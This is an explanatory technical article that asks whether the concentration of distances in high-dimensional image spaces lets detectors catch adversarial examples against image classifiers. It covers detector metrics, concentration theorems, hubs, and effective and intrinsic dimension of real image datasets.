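# Distance concentration in high-dimensional image spaces and the detection of adversarial examples

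## What does it mean to tell an adversarial neighbourhood from a clean one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Photographs are the standard case. For example, a person looking at the altered picture still sees a frog, while the classifier outputs "truck". The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to spam filters in 2004, and reports that in 2013 two groups independently discovered an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks.

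Detection tries to catch altered inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's output. It leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike defences that retrain it to resist the alteration. One proposed method uses the distances between images. In a space with thousands of dimensions, distances between independent random points are nearly equal because the differences in many separate coordinates average out. If ordinary images share this regularity, the distances between them fall in a narrow range, and an altered image might be detectable by distances outside that range.

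### An image as a point

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a small benchmark. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One of the test images is a photograph of a frog. Each of its pixels has a red, a green and a blue intensity between 0 and 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. The photograph therefore consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which are the coordinates of a single point in a 3,072-dimensional space called the image space.

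Two images are then two points, x and y, and there is more than one way to measure the distance between them. The Euclidean distance, √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²), extends ordinary straight-line distance to any number of coordinates. The maximum norm, max |xᵢ − yᵢ|, counts only the coordinate that differs most. Changes can rank very differently under the two measures. Brightening every channel of every pixel of the frog by 8 steps out of 255 moves the picture 0.031 in the maximum norm but √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 in Euclidean distance. Switching one channel of one pixel from 0 to full intensity moves it exactly 1 in both. The single-channel change is therefore about 32 times larger than the brightening in the maximum norm, but smaller in Euclidean distance.

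Researchers tend to use the maximum norm to limit an attack and the Euclidean distance to compare different images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) explains that they switch because two unrelated pictures nearly always have a pixel that is dark in one and bright in the other, so their maximum-norm distance is close to 1 whatever they show.

Distance can also be measured in a second space, that of the network's embeddings. A neural network processes the frog image in layers, and the embedding is the vector of numbers that a chosen layer outputs. The last part of the network predicts the class from this vector. Two photographs of frogs that differ in almost every pixel can have embeddings close together, because training pushes the network to group images by class.

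### The attacker's budget

An attacker adds a perturbation η to the frog x and submits x + η. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the change: in the maximum norm, no coordinate may move by more than ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, and remark that to their knowledge nobody has given reasons for these choices. Their own measurements suggest how little an attacker needs. A small convolutional network with ordinary training got 60% of test images wrong when the attacker could move each channel by one step in 255, 99% at four steps and all of them at eight. (These figures include images that the network would have misclassified anyway.)

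To find η, the attacker usually computes how slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would change the classifier's error, takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, trims any pixel change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. The budget limits only the pixel changes, not how far the embedding moves.

### Two things that both go by the name of neighbourhood

The frog's perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within budget of it. In the maximum norm, this ball is a cube, 16/255 wide when ε is 8/255. Each of the 3,072 channels can then take 17 values, so the number of distinct images in the cube has about 3,780 digits. Work on robust classification is largely about this set. For example, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats training as a contest in which the attacker searches the ball for the input with the highest error and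 the network's parameters are adjusted to keep that error low.

Detection by distance uses a different set, made of real photographs. The defender keeps a collection of clean images, the reference set, and finds the k members nearest to each new input. These k images are the clean neighbourhood if the input is the untouched frog, and the adversarial neighbourhood if it is the altered one. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) defines neighbourhoods in this way, as a set of K reference points that depends on the query. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that the reference set can be quite small, since a random batch of 100 normal images, with k = 20, was enough for its purposes.

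An adversarial neighbourhood, like a clean one, consists entirely of unaltered images, not adversarial examples. The two may even share some images, but they can differ in which images they contain and how far away those images are.

The two sets also differ greatly in scale. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the maximum-norm distance from every CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.220, about seven times an attack budget of 0.031. If an attacker with that budget alters the frog so that the classifier labels it "truck", the triangle inequality implies that the altered picture is still at least 0.189 from every truck in the training set. If it has moved close to those trucks, it has done so in the embedding rather than in image space.

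### The hypothesis

Kaul and colleagues give a recent version of the argument for detection. They describe clean neighbourhoods whose diameters concentrate around a typical distance, adversarial ones with an added expansion, and a simple threshold that separates the two with a bounded error rate. Stripped of the details of their method, the hypothesis has three steps:

1. Distances from a clean input to the reference images fall in a narrow range.
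2. An adversarial perturbation moves the input's distances out of that range.
3. A threshold on those distances catches the move.

Each can fail while the others hold. Clean distances may vary more than random points would suggest. An aeroplane against an empty sky could lie close to many pictures, and a cluttered street scene far from nearly all of them. The clean range may instead be narrow, but the perturbation too small to move an image's distances outside it. Ma and colleagues construct an example in which a normal point and an adversarial one each have 50 neighbours at the same mean distance, 0.19. No threshold on mean distance could tell the two apart, but a measure of how quickly neighbours accumulate with growing radius does (1.53 for the normal point, 4.36 for the adversarial one). A perturbation may also shift the distances substantially and still go undetected, because many clean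 images already have distances that large or because the attacker has added a correction that brings the distances back into the clean range.

### Detectors and how researchers grade them

A detector reduces the neighbourhood to a number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) study models that link images with text. To detect adversarial inputs with a single score, they measure each new input's embedding against a batch of clean reference embeddings and flag the input if the score exceeds the threshold, τ. The score can be as simple as the average distance to the ten nearest references. They set τ on 80% of a mixed collection of clean and adversarial inputs and test on the remaining 20%. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes a detector in use, where the adversary replaces the clean input with an altered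 one and the system should reject whatever the detector flags.

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector would reject 500 of the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images. Lowering the threshold τ catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. A pair of rates at one threshold is therefore a poor measure of the score itself, so researchers mostly report two other figures.

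The AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ordering. FPR95 is the false positive rate, or the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs. A detector with a high AUC can still flag many clean inputs at that threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one detector that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested had an AUC of 91.85% but an FPR95 of 29.41%.

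All these figures also depend on the type of attack. An oblivious attack ignores the detector, though the attacker may know every parameter of the classifier. An adaptive attack takes the detector into account. In one version that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried, the attacker subtracts a tenth of the detector's score from the quantity the attack maximises, so each step has to fool the model while keeping the score down. The attacker computes that score using a different batch of clean references from the one the detector will use.

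The distinction matters because, according to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences after testing them against weak attackers, then seeing stronger attackers break them. NIST cites work by Carlini and Wagner that got past ten detection methods. A high AUC under an oblivious attack is evidence about step 2 of the hypothesis for that attack, but only weak evidence about step 3 once an attacker knows the threshold exists.

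### A shift in the average is not a separation

Much of the case for distance-based detection rests on claims about averages. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an adversarial embedding has a greater expected distance to a random clean embedding than the unaltered original does. This inequality is weaker than their conclusion that a large distance strongly indicates an attack, because it puts no lower limit on the size of the gap and leaves open how widely the distances of clean images vary.

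The theorem is also hard to apply in practice because it compares the altered frog image with the same image before the attack, which the defender does not have. Suppose the attack raises the image's average distance from 9.0 to 9.4, while clean images range from 7 to 14. The distance has increased, as the theorem predicts, but 9.4 is still ordinary for a clean image.

Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a normal curve, and the scores of adversarial inputs follow another of the same width, centred half a standard deviation higher. With enough data, any statistical test would confirm that the averages differ, but the two curves share about 80% of their area. *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) gives a conversion equivalent to AUC = Φ(d/√2) for curves of equal width whose centres lie d standard deviations apart, where Φ(z) is the share of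 a standard normal curve below z. With d = 0.5, the AUC is about 64%. A single threshold halfway between the centres would catch 60% of attacks and reject 40% of clean images. To catch 95% of attacks, the detector would have to reject 87% of clean images.

The other rows of the table follow from the same formula and the same pair of curves.

| Distance between the centres, in standard deviations | Area the curves share | AUC | FPR95 |
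|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 87% |
| 1 | 62% | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 32% | 92% | 36% |
| 3 | 13% | 98% | 9% |
| 4 | 5% | 99.8% | 0.9% |

The table is a guide to proportions only, because real scores may not follow bell curves and an attack may change the width of the distribution as well as its centre. Still, it suggests that step 3 needs a shift several times the natural spread of clean scores if false alarms are to be rare.

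Small shifts are much easier to detect in batches than in single inputs. Averaging the scores of 50 independent inputs shrinks the random spread by a factor of √50, about seven. The same shift of half a standard deviation is then about 3.5 standard deviations of the average, and the AUC for telling an adversarial batch from a clean one is above 99%. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses roughly this setting, applying a statistical test to whole sets of inputs. For most of its datasets and models, the test needed no more than 50 adversarial examples to tell them from clean data. One attack took at least 100, and the test failed on adversarial examples against decision trees for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

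Later work reported that this kind of test missed adversarial data altogether. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attributed this to how researchers had set up the test, corrected the setup in three respects and found the difference again. There is therefore fairly good evidence that natural and adversarial images differ as populations. But a detector in front of a classifier receives one image at a time, so it needs a gap like those in the bottom rows of the table.

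## Why do distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimension?

Detection relies on distances falling within a narrow range. That range comes from a result about random points, which in its simplest form assumes that all their coordinates are independent. Colour static meets this assumption because each channel of each pixel takes its value independently of the others. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to match, and the next section covers how much that weakens the result.

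### The distance outgrows its spread

The squared distance between two independent random points x and y with d coordinates each is a sum of d terms, (xᵢ − yᵢ)². If each term has mean a and standard deviation b, the sum has mean ad. If the terms are also independent, their variances add, so the sum has variance b²d and standard deviation b√d. The mean grows like d but the standard deviation only like √d, because unusually large and small terms mostly offset each other. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is b/(a√d), which shrinks as d grows.

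If we write the squared distance as ad(1 + δ), then δ is typically about b/(a√d). For small δ, √(1 + δ) is close to 1 + δ/2, so the distance is about √(ad), give or take b/(2√a), which does not depend on d. Distances therefore grow like √d while their standard deviation approaches a constant. They become "nearly equal" only relative to their size, and their absolute spread is about the same in a million dimensions as in a thousand.

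For static with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each image is a random point in the unit cube. The squared difference of two such values has mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. With the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the mean squared distance is 3,072/6 = 512 and its standard deviation is √(3,072 × 7/180) ≈ 10.9. The typical distance is √512 ≈ 22.6, and its standard deviation is 10.9/(2 × 22.6) ≈ 0.24. About 95% of pairs of static images are between 22.1 and 23.1 apart. The same formulas cover other image sizes:

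| Colour image | Coordinates | Typical distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 12 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 10 by 10 | 300 | 7.1 | 0.24 | 3.4% |
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 22.6 | 0.24 | 1.1% |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 158.4 | 0.24 | 0.15% |

### The nearest of 50,000 points

Many detectors use only the nearest members of the reference set, so the extreme distances matter more than the average. Suppose the query is one static image and the reference set is 50,000 others, the same number as CIFAR-10's training images. The variation due to the query is now common to all the distances, so their standard deviation around their shared mean drops from 0.24 to 0.22.

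The distances roughly follow a bell curve, and the smallest of 50,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 4.2 standard deviations below the mean. The nearest reference image is therefore about 4.2 × 0.22 ≈ 0.9 closer than the average of 22.6, at a distance of 21.7, which is 4% less. The twentieth nearest is at about 21.9 and the farthest at about 23.6. Even with a million times as many reference images, the nearest would be less than 7% closer than average.

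The nearest neighbour stands out more in lower dimensions. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) found that, for 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional unit cube, the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 1.97, which is 31% less than the average distance of 2.87 between two points. This relative gap closes as the dimension rises, provided that the number of points grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. This is known as the empty space paradox, and *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (Pestov, 2010) proved it for cubes, balls and several other spaces.

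### When nearest neighbours lose their meaning

Database researchers met the problem when they searched for the stored record most similar to a query. If every record is about equally far away, the nearest one is hardly a better answer than any other. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a general condition under which this happens. They considered a fixed number n of independent data points, all from the same distribution, and an independent query, and let the dimension d grow. Write D for the distance from the query to a data point, and D_min and D_max for the smallest and largest of the n distances. Their theorem is:

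If Var(Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ]) → 0 for some constant p > 0, then for every ε > 0 the probability that D_max ≤ (1 + ε)·D_min tends to 1.

The quantity in the condition is the relative variance, which equals 1.4/d for static in the unit cube with p = 2 and so tends to zero as d grows. The proof uses the fact that Dᵖ divided by its mean has mean 1. If the variance of this ratio tends to zero, the ratio is close to 1 with high probability. Because n is fixed, all n ratios are then close to 1 simultaneously with high probability, so the largest divided by the smallest is also close to 1.

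The condition is on the distances, so it can hold even when the coordinates depend on one another. Beyer and colleagues give several examples, including data in which each coordinate is a new random number plus half the previous coordinate. The condition fails when each point's coordinates are all equal, because the points then lie on a line and the problem is one-dimensional however many coordinates they have.

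A limit theorem doesn't establish how many dimensions are needed for the effect to appear. Simulations with a million data points and 1,000 queries tested this. For uniform data, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. The chain of correlated coordinates behaved almost identically. Points confined to a two-dimensional plane kept the large difference between nearest and farthest distances found in two-dimensional data, even when the plane lay in a 100-dimensional space.

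The theorem shows when distances concentrate but not when they stay spread out. Durrant and Kabán (2009) proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbour’ Meaningful: A Converse Theorem and Implications*. They assume a sample large enough that the mean of Dᵖ lies between the smallest and largest observed values. Under this assumption, if D_max/D_min tends to 1, the relative variance must tend to zero. So if the relative variance does not tend to zero, the nearest and farthest points stay distinguishable as the dimension grows.

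The last step of their proof also requires the distances to have thin tails, but the statement omits this condition. For example, if one in every d² points lies d times as far away as the rest, almost every sample will look concentrated, yet the relative variance will stay near 1. This exception doesn't apply to images if their mean squared distance grows in proportion to d, because pixel values between 0 and 1 keep every squared distance from exceeding d.

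The converse is useful because it applies to data with shared structure. Durrant and Kabán analyse models in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus independent noise. In one example, a single factor, uniform between 0 and 2, contributes equally to every coordinate. By their formula, as dimension grows, the relative variance of a point's squared length tends to 0.8 without noise and to about 0.26 when the noise has variance 1. Neither limit is zero, so the lengths don't concentrate in either case. They would concentrate if the share of coordinates that depend on the factor shrank to zero and the rest contained only noise.

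Their real data fit this picture, though less firmly than they suggest. In a set of gene measurements with 9,857 dimensions, every sample had at least half the others within 1.29 times the distance to its nearest neighbour. Distances were far more spread out in a collection of conference papers with 13,649 word-count dimensions, so dimension alone does not determine how much distances concentrate. But the gene set had only 25 samples and the text set had 1,740, and a smaller sample makes the nearest neighbour look relatively farther away regardless of the data's structure.

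### How rare the exceptions are

The variance alone gives a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest of 50,000 points. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, allows up to 1/4.2², or nearly 6%, of the distances to lie more than 4.2 standard deviations from the mean. That would be about 2,800 reference images, whereas a normal distribution predicts about one. The 4% figure above relies on the normal distribution's thinner tail.

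Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, proves that the tail is indeed this thin. The theorem concerns sub-Gaussian coordinates, whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of some bell curve; values within fixed limits, such as pixel intensities, always qualify. Let X have d independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, each with mean square 1, and let K measure the heaviest tail among them. Then for every t ≥ 0,

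P(| ‖X‖ − √d | ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−c·t²/K⁴),

where ‖X‖ is the Euclidean length of X and c is a positive constant that depends on neither d nor the distribution. Almost all the probability lies in a shell around the sphere of radius √d, and the thickness of the shell does not grow with d. To obtain distances, apply the theorem to the difference x − y, rescaled so that each coordinate has mean square 1 (for the unit cube, multiply by √6). The proof first bounds the sum of the squared coordinates with Bernstein's inequality, a standard tail bound for sums of independent variables, and then takes the square root much as in the calculation above. It leaves c unspecified, so the theorem fixes the shape of the tail but cannot by itself produce a figure like 4%.

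The coordinates must be independent, not merely uncorrelated. Vershynin leaves a counterexample as an exercise, and static with variable contrast is one. Each image starts as independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, which are then all multiplied by a contrast factor chosen separately for each image, 0.5 or 1.32 with equal chance. The coordinates are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and the mean squared distance between two such images is still 2d. But the distances cluster around three values: 0.71√d for two low-contrast images, 1.41√d for a mixed pair and 1.87√d for two high-contrast ones. The ratios between these values stay the same as d grows, so the distances never become nearly equal.

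### Concentration of measure

Everything so far concerns distances between pairs of points. Concentration of measure is a property of the whole distribution, and mathematicians express it through sets. Let A be any set that holds at least half of the probability, and let A_ε be A together with all points within distance ε of it. Pestov defines the concentration function as

α(ε) = 1 − inf{ μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 },

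where μ(A) is the probability of A. In words, α(ε) is the largest share of the distribution that can lie farther than ε from a set holding half of it. The measure concentrates if α falls steeply as ε grows from zero.

Suppose each coordinate of an image can take only two values, and the distance between two images is the fraction of coordinates in which they differ. For the uniform distribution on these images, α(ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²d), which is about one in five million when d = 3,072 and ε = 0.05. So for any set containing half of the images, all but at most about one in five million images are either in the set or can be moved into it by changing at most 153 of their 3,072 coordinates.

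It follows that a 1-Lipschitz function f, one whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them, is nearly constant over most of the space. If M is the median of f, the set where f ≤ M has probability at least 1/2. Every point within ε of that set has f ≤ M + ε, so f exceeds M + ε with probability at most α(ε). The same argument applied to the set where f ≥ M gives the same bound for f falling below M − ε, so f differs from M by more than ε with probability at most 2α(ε).

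For static in the unit cube, Vershynin bounds how far a 1-Lipschitz function typically departs from its mean, and the bound does not grow with d. Two static images of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart, so such a function could differ by 22.6 between them, but for nearly all pairs it differs by an amount of order one. For example, the average brightness of these images has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.005, slightly more than one step on the 255-step pixel scale. A classifier's scores are also functions on image space, and concentration of measure is one explanation, discussed below, of why small changes to an image can alter them.

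Pestov derives distance concentration from the fact that the distance from a fixed point is a 1-Lipschitz function, by the triangle inequality. Distances from a point ω therefore cluster around their median, R(ω). The function R is also 1-Lipschitz, so it takes nearly the same value at nearly every ω. Each pair of data points has a small probability of being at a distance far from this common value, and the sum of these probabilities over all pairs is at most about n² times a quantity that shrinks exponentially in d. If d is large enough, even the 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 points can therefore all have nearly the same distance. The theorem of Beyer and colleagues is for a fixed n, so it does not cover growing collections of points.

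The converse does not hold, so nearly equal distances alone are no evidence that a smooth function must be nearly constant or that every large set is close to almost every point. Consider the 3,072 images that are black except for one channel of one pixel at full intensity. Any two of them are exactly √2 apart, and two random draws coincide only once in 3,072 times, so distances concentrate almost perfectly and their relative variance vanishes as the images get larger. Now let A be half of these images. The function "distance to A" is 1-Lipschitz, but it is 0 on A and √2, the full typical distance, on the other half.

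### Other ways to measure distance

The Euclidean distance is the p = 2 case of the family (Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) studies this family through the relative contrast, the average distance divided by the nearest one (1.04 for the 50,000 static images). When the coordinates are independent and d is large, the contrast depends on (1/p)·(1/√d)·(σ/μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ in one coordinate. This expression is also the relative spread of the distances, which for static with 3,072 coordinates is 1.5% for p = 1/2, 1.3% for p = 1, 1.1% for p = 2 and 0.9% for p = 4. A smaller p makes the spread slightly larger, but for every fixed p it still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

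Distances between random images in the maximum norm cluster just below their upper limit of 1, as they do between unrelated photographs. Averaging over coordinates does not explain this, because the maximum norm takes the largest coordinate difference rather than a sum. Between two CIFAR-10-sized images of random static, the distance averages 0.984, with a standard deviation of 0.008.

Earlier work looked for an exponent p, including values below 1, at which distances concentrate more slowly. Durrant and Kabán object that those analyses assumed independent coordinates, which is unrealistic for most data. They keep the Euclidean distance and change the assumptions about the data instead. The results for static support their choice. Moving from p = 2 to p = 1/2 raises the relative spread by less than half, whereas one shared contrast factor stops the spread from shrinking toward zero as dimension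 grows.

### Hubs

Although all distances are nearly equal, the small differences that remain are not evenly shared out. Some points become near neighbours of very many others, and researchers call them hubs. The cause shows up when distances are split at the centre c of the data:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x − c‖² + ‖y − c‖² − 2(x − c)·(y − c).

The second term is the same for every query x, so a reference image y that lies closer to the centre is closer to all queries. This matters little in three dimensions, because a point can be a near neighbour only of the points around it. In high dimension, no point has others around it in that sense, so being slightly closer to the centre decides which reference images are near neighbours.

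The effect is surprisingly large. Suppose we list the ten nearest neighbours of each of 50,000 static images of CIFAR-10 size, so that an image appears on ten lists on average. Typical images are 16.0 from the centre. By the bell-curve approximation, an image at 15.74, which is 1.6% closer, appears on about 70 lists, while an image at 16.26 appears on almost none.

A detector can therefore find many of the same reference images in the clean neighbourhoods of unrelated inputs. The split at the centre also shows that the average squared distance from x to the whole reference set is ‖x − c‖² plus a constant, up to sampling error. A score that averages over the whole set, rather than only the nearest members, is in effect the input's distance from the centre of the data and carries no information about which reference images are close.

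### Why clusters keep neighbours meaningful

All of this assumes that the query and data come from a single cloud of points, not from separate clusters. Beyer and colleagues describe the case in which every query is sure to fall inside one of several tight clusters. The points in that cluster are clearly nearer than all others, while the remaining clusters are roughly equally far away. Choosing a single nearest point within the cluster still means little, so they recommend returning the whole cluster.

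The groups need not be far apart in relative terms. If we add a second cloud of 50,000 static images, shifted by 0.18 in every coordinate, its centre lies 10 away from that of the first. A query from the first cloud is typically 22.6 from images in its own cloud and 24.7 from images in the other, only 9% farther. But the gap of 2.1 is more than eight times the spread of either set of distances. Even the closest image in the second cloud, at about 23.7, is farther away than the average image in the first, so every near neighbour comes from the query's own cloud. The concentration of distances helps here because it keeps the two ranges from overlapping.

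This explains an observation in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021). Classifiers that label a point by its nearest neighbours stay reasonably accurate in high dimension, although concentration might seem to reduce them to random guessing. Identifying the nearest cluster is enough to label a point, even if the nearest point in that cluster is uncertain. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) reaches a similar result for data obscured by noise. In its simulations the expected relative contrast went to zero in every case, but in some of them a point's nearest neighbour in the noisy data was still very likely to be its true one.

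Beyer and colleagues add that clustering doesn't help when the query falls outside all the clusters. The query is then about equally far from each cluster, so choosing the nearest cluster is as arbitrary as choosing the nearest point in data without clusters.

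## Do distances between real images concentrate in the same way?

Distances between photographs vary more than distances between images of colour static, for two reasons. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match, so its 3,072 coordinates carry far fewer than 3,072 independent pieces of information, and photographs of similar things form groups. In measurements on CIFAR-10 classes, the relative spread of distances is at least 24 times that of static, about what a Gaussian cloud with 5 to 13 independent coordinates would produce.

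### The effective dimension

If one pixel of the frog photograph is dark green, the next one probably is too. This similarity between neighboring pixels usually makes images vary much more at low spatial frequencies than at high ones, and *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows this pattern in CIFAR-10. Most of the difference between two pictures therefore comes from broad patches of light and dark rather than fine detail.

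The covariance matrix records how each pair of coordinates varies together. A suitable rotation of the axes removes the correlations without changing any distance. The variances along the new axes are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the matrix. These are all equal for static, but for photographs a few are very large and most are tiny.

Sao (2026), in *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry*, works out what this does to distances when the data are Gaussian, so that uncorrelated coordinates are also independent. Take two independent points x and y. Their difference along axis i is normal with mean 0 and variance 2λᵢ, so its square is 2λᵢzᵢ², where zᵢ is a standard normal variable. Since zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, adding up the axes gives

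mean of ‖x − y‖² = 2·Σλᵢ, variance of ‖x − y‖² = 8·Σλᵢ².

The standard deviation divided by the mean is then

√(8·Σλᵢ²) / (2·Σλᵢ) = √(2/r), where r = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The quantity r is the effective dimension, sometimes called the participation ratio. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, r equals n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that shrinking one of the nonzero eigenvalues moves r to between n − 1 and n. So r counts axes but gives little weight to those along which the data hardly vary.

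With 3,072 equal eigenvalues, the relative standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/3,072), or about 2.6%. (For static in the unit cube it is 2.1%, because uniform values have no tails.) With an effective dimension of 20, it is √(2/20), or about 32%. The relative standard deviation of the distance itself is about half as large, 1.3% and 16% respectively. With 3,072 equal eigenvalues, 95% of pairs therefore lie within about 2.5% of the typical distance. With an effective dimension of 20, they range from 0.69 to 1.31 times the typical distance, so one pair can easily be 1.5 times as far apart as another.

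### Why more pixels barely help

The variances of single pixels don't show this unevenness. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) found that pixels across an image have comparable variances, while the covariance eigenvalues of face photographs and ImageNet patches fall roughly as a power law. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes the same pattern across varied image datasets, with about ten large eigenvalues followed by a long power-law stretch that uncorrelated Gaussian data lack.

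*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) found that for CIFAR-10, the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−1.35) between the 11th and the 200th, with an almost perfect fit. If this law held for all 3,072 eigenvalues, the effective dimension would be about 8. This estimate is rough because the fit excludes the first ten eigenvalues, which contribute nearly all of Σλᵢ².

The same extrapolation shows why higher resolution does little to concentrate distances between real images. The effective dimension would be about 9 at 150,528 coordinates and could not exceed 9.4 at any resolution, because the later eigenvalues add almost nothing to either sum. For static, the same increase in size cuts the relative spread of distances from 1.1% to 0.15%.

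A firmer upper limit comes from single classes. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) reports that, on average, 98 axes explain 90% of the variance within a CIFAR-10 class. Even if those axes shared the 90% equally, Σλᵢ² would be at least 0.9²/98 of (Σλᵢ)², which caps the effective dimension at about 121. (The participation ratio of 260 given there for the same classes breaks this cap, so it must come from a different formula.)

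### Measured spread

These figures are all based on covariances, and converting them to distances assumes Gaussian data. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports a direct measurement. For each image in 17 classes, they computed the Euclidean distance to the average image of its class, then divided the standard deviation of those distances by their mean. The values for static follow from the cube model.

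| Images | Coordinates | Relative spread of the distance to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 3,072 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 3,072 | 20% (trucks) to 33% (birds) |
| Static | 150,528 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, seven classes | 150,528 | 15% to 24% |

Frogs are near the top, at 32%. A Gaussian cloud with effective dimension r has a relative spread of about 1/√(2r) in this distance. The CIFAR-10 classes therefore behave like clouds with r between about 5 and 13, and the ImageNet classes like clouds with r between about 9 and 22. These values agree fairly well with the power-law estimate.

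Part of the spread comes from differences in contrast rather than correlated pixels. As with the variable-contrast static described earlier, a low-contrast image such as a foggy scene lies closer to the average image than a sunlit one does. When Huang and colleagues rescaled each koala photograph to the same contrast, most of the long tail of distances disappeared. The values of r above are therefore Gaussian equivalents, and the effective dimension computed from the covariance could be higher.

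A defender could rescale every image to the same distance from the centre before measuring, but in the Gaussian model this removes only half the variance of the squared distance. The other half comes from the angle between the two images as seen from the centre, which rescaling doesn't change. For r = 20, the relative spread falls from 32% to about 22%. Rescaling would also make the average squared distance to the whole reference set nearly constant, including for attacked images, since they are rescaled too.

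### Intrinsic dimension

Papers on this subject more often quote the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface near which the data lie. If images lie near a smooth m-dimensional surface, the number within a small distance t of a given image grows like tᵐ. The larger m is, the more of these neighbours lie at nearly the same distance from that image.

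*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the intrinsic dimension m with a standard maximum-likelihood estimator. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate of m is 1 divided by the average of log(T_k/T_j) over all images and all j below k. With k between 3 and 20, the estimates range from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

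Huang and colleagues also use the angles between neighbours. They compare the distances and angles around each image with those in simulated balls of every candidate dimension and pick the dimension that matches best. Variation in contrast distorts the average angle, so they also ran a corrected version that ignores it. On synthetic data with a true dimension of 70 and uneven contrast, the original method returned 23 and the corrected one 67. The corrected figures are therefore more credible for photographs.

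| Estimate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues, whole datasets | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Huang and colleagues, two classes each, original method | 14–20 | 19–21 | 25–28 |
| Huang and colleagues, same classes, corrected for contrast | 14–20 | 32–34 | 39–59 |

None of these estimates should be taken as exact. Pope and colleagues checked their estimator on pictures from an image generator, where the number of inputs left free to vary sets an upper limit on the true dimension. With 10 free inputs, the estimates for one class of dog settled near 10. With 64 and with 128, they were almost the same, about 32 at most, so the method may not be able to distinguish 60 dimensions from 120. Three other estimators gave 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on pictures of the handwritten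 digit 1 and got results from 8 to 85, though seven of the eight were below 16. Huang and colleagues also cite estimates of 66 to 152 for single MNIST digits, based on diffusion models, a kind of image generator. Despite their differences, the estimates all put the dimension roughly in the tens, perhaps at a hundred or so, but not in the thousands.

Intrinsic dimension can be smaller or larger than effective dimension. Pictures of a small bright dot on a black background have an intrinsic dimension of 2, because they differ only in the dot's two coordinates. Their effective dimension can be in the hundreds, because dots in different places light up different pixels. A Gaussian cloud with the power-law eigenvalues above has an intrinsic dimension of 3,072 but an effective dimension of about 8. The effective dimension governs distances between typical pairs, and the intrinsic dimension governs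 how distances grow from the nearest neighbour outwards. The two are broadly similar for photographs, though this is not mathematically necessary.

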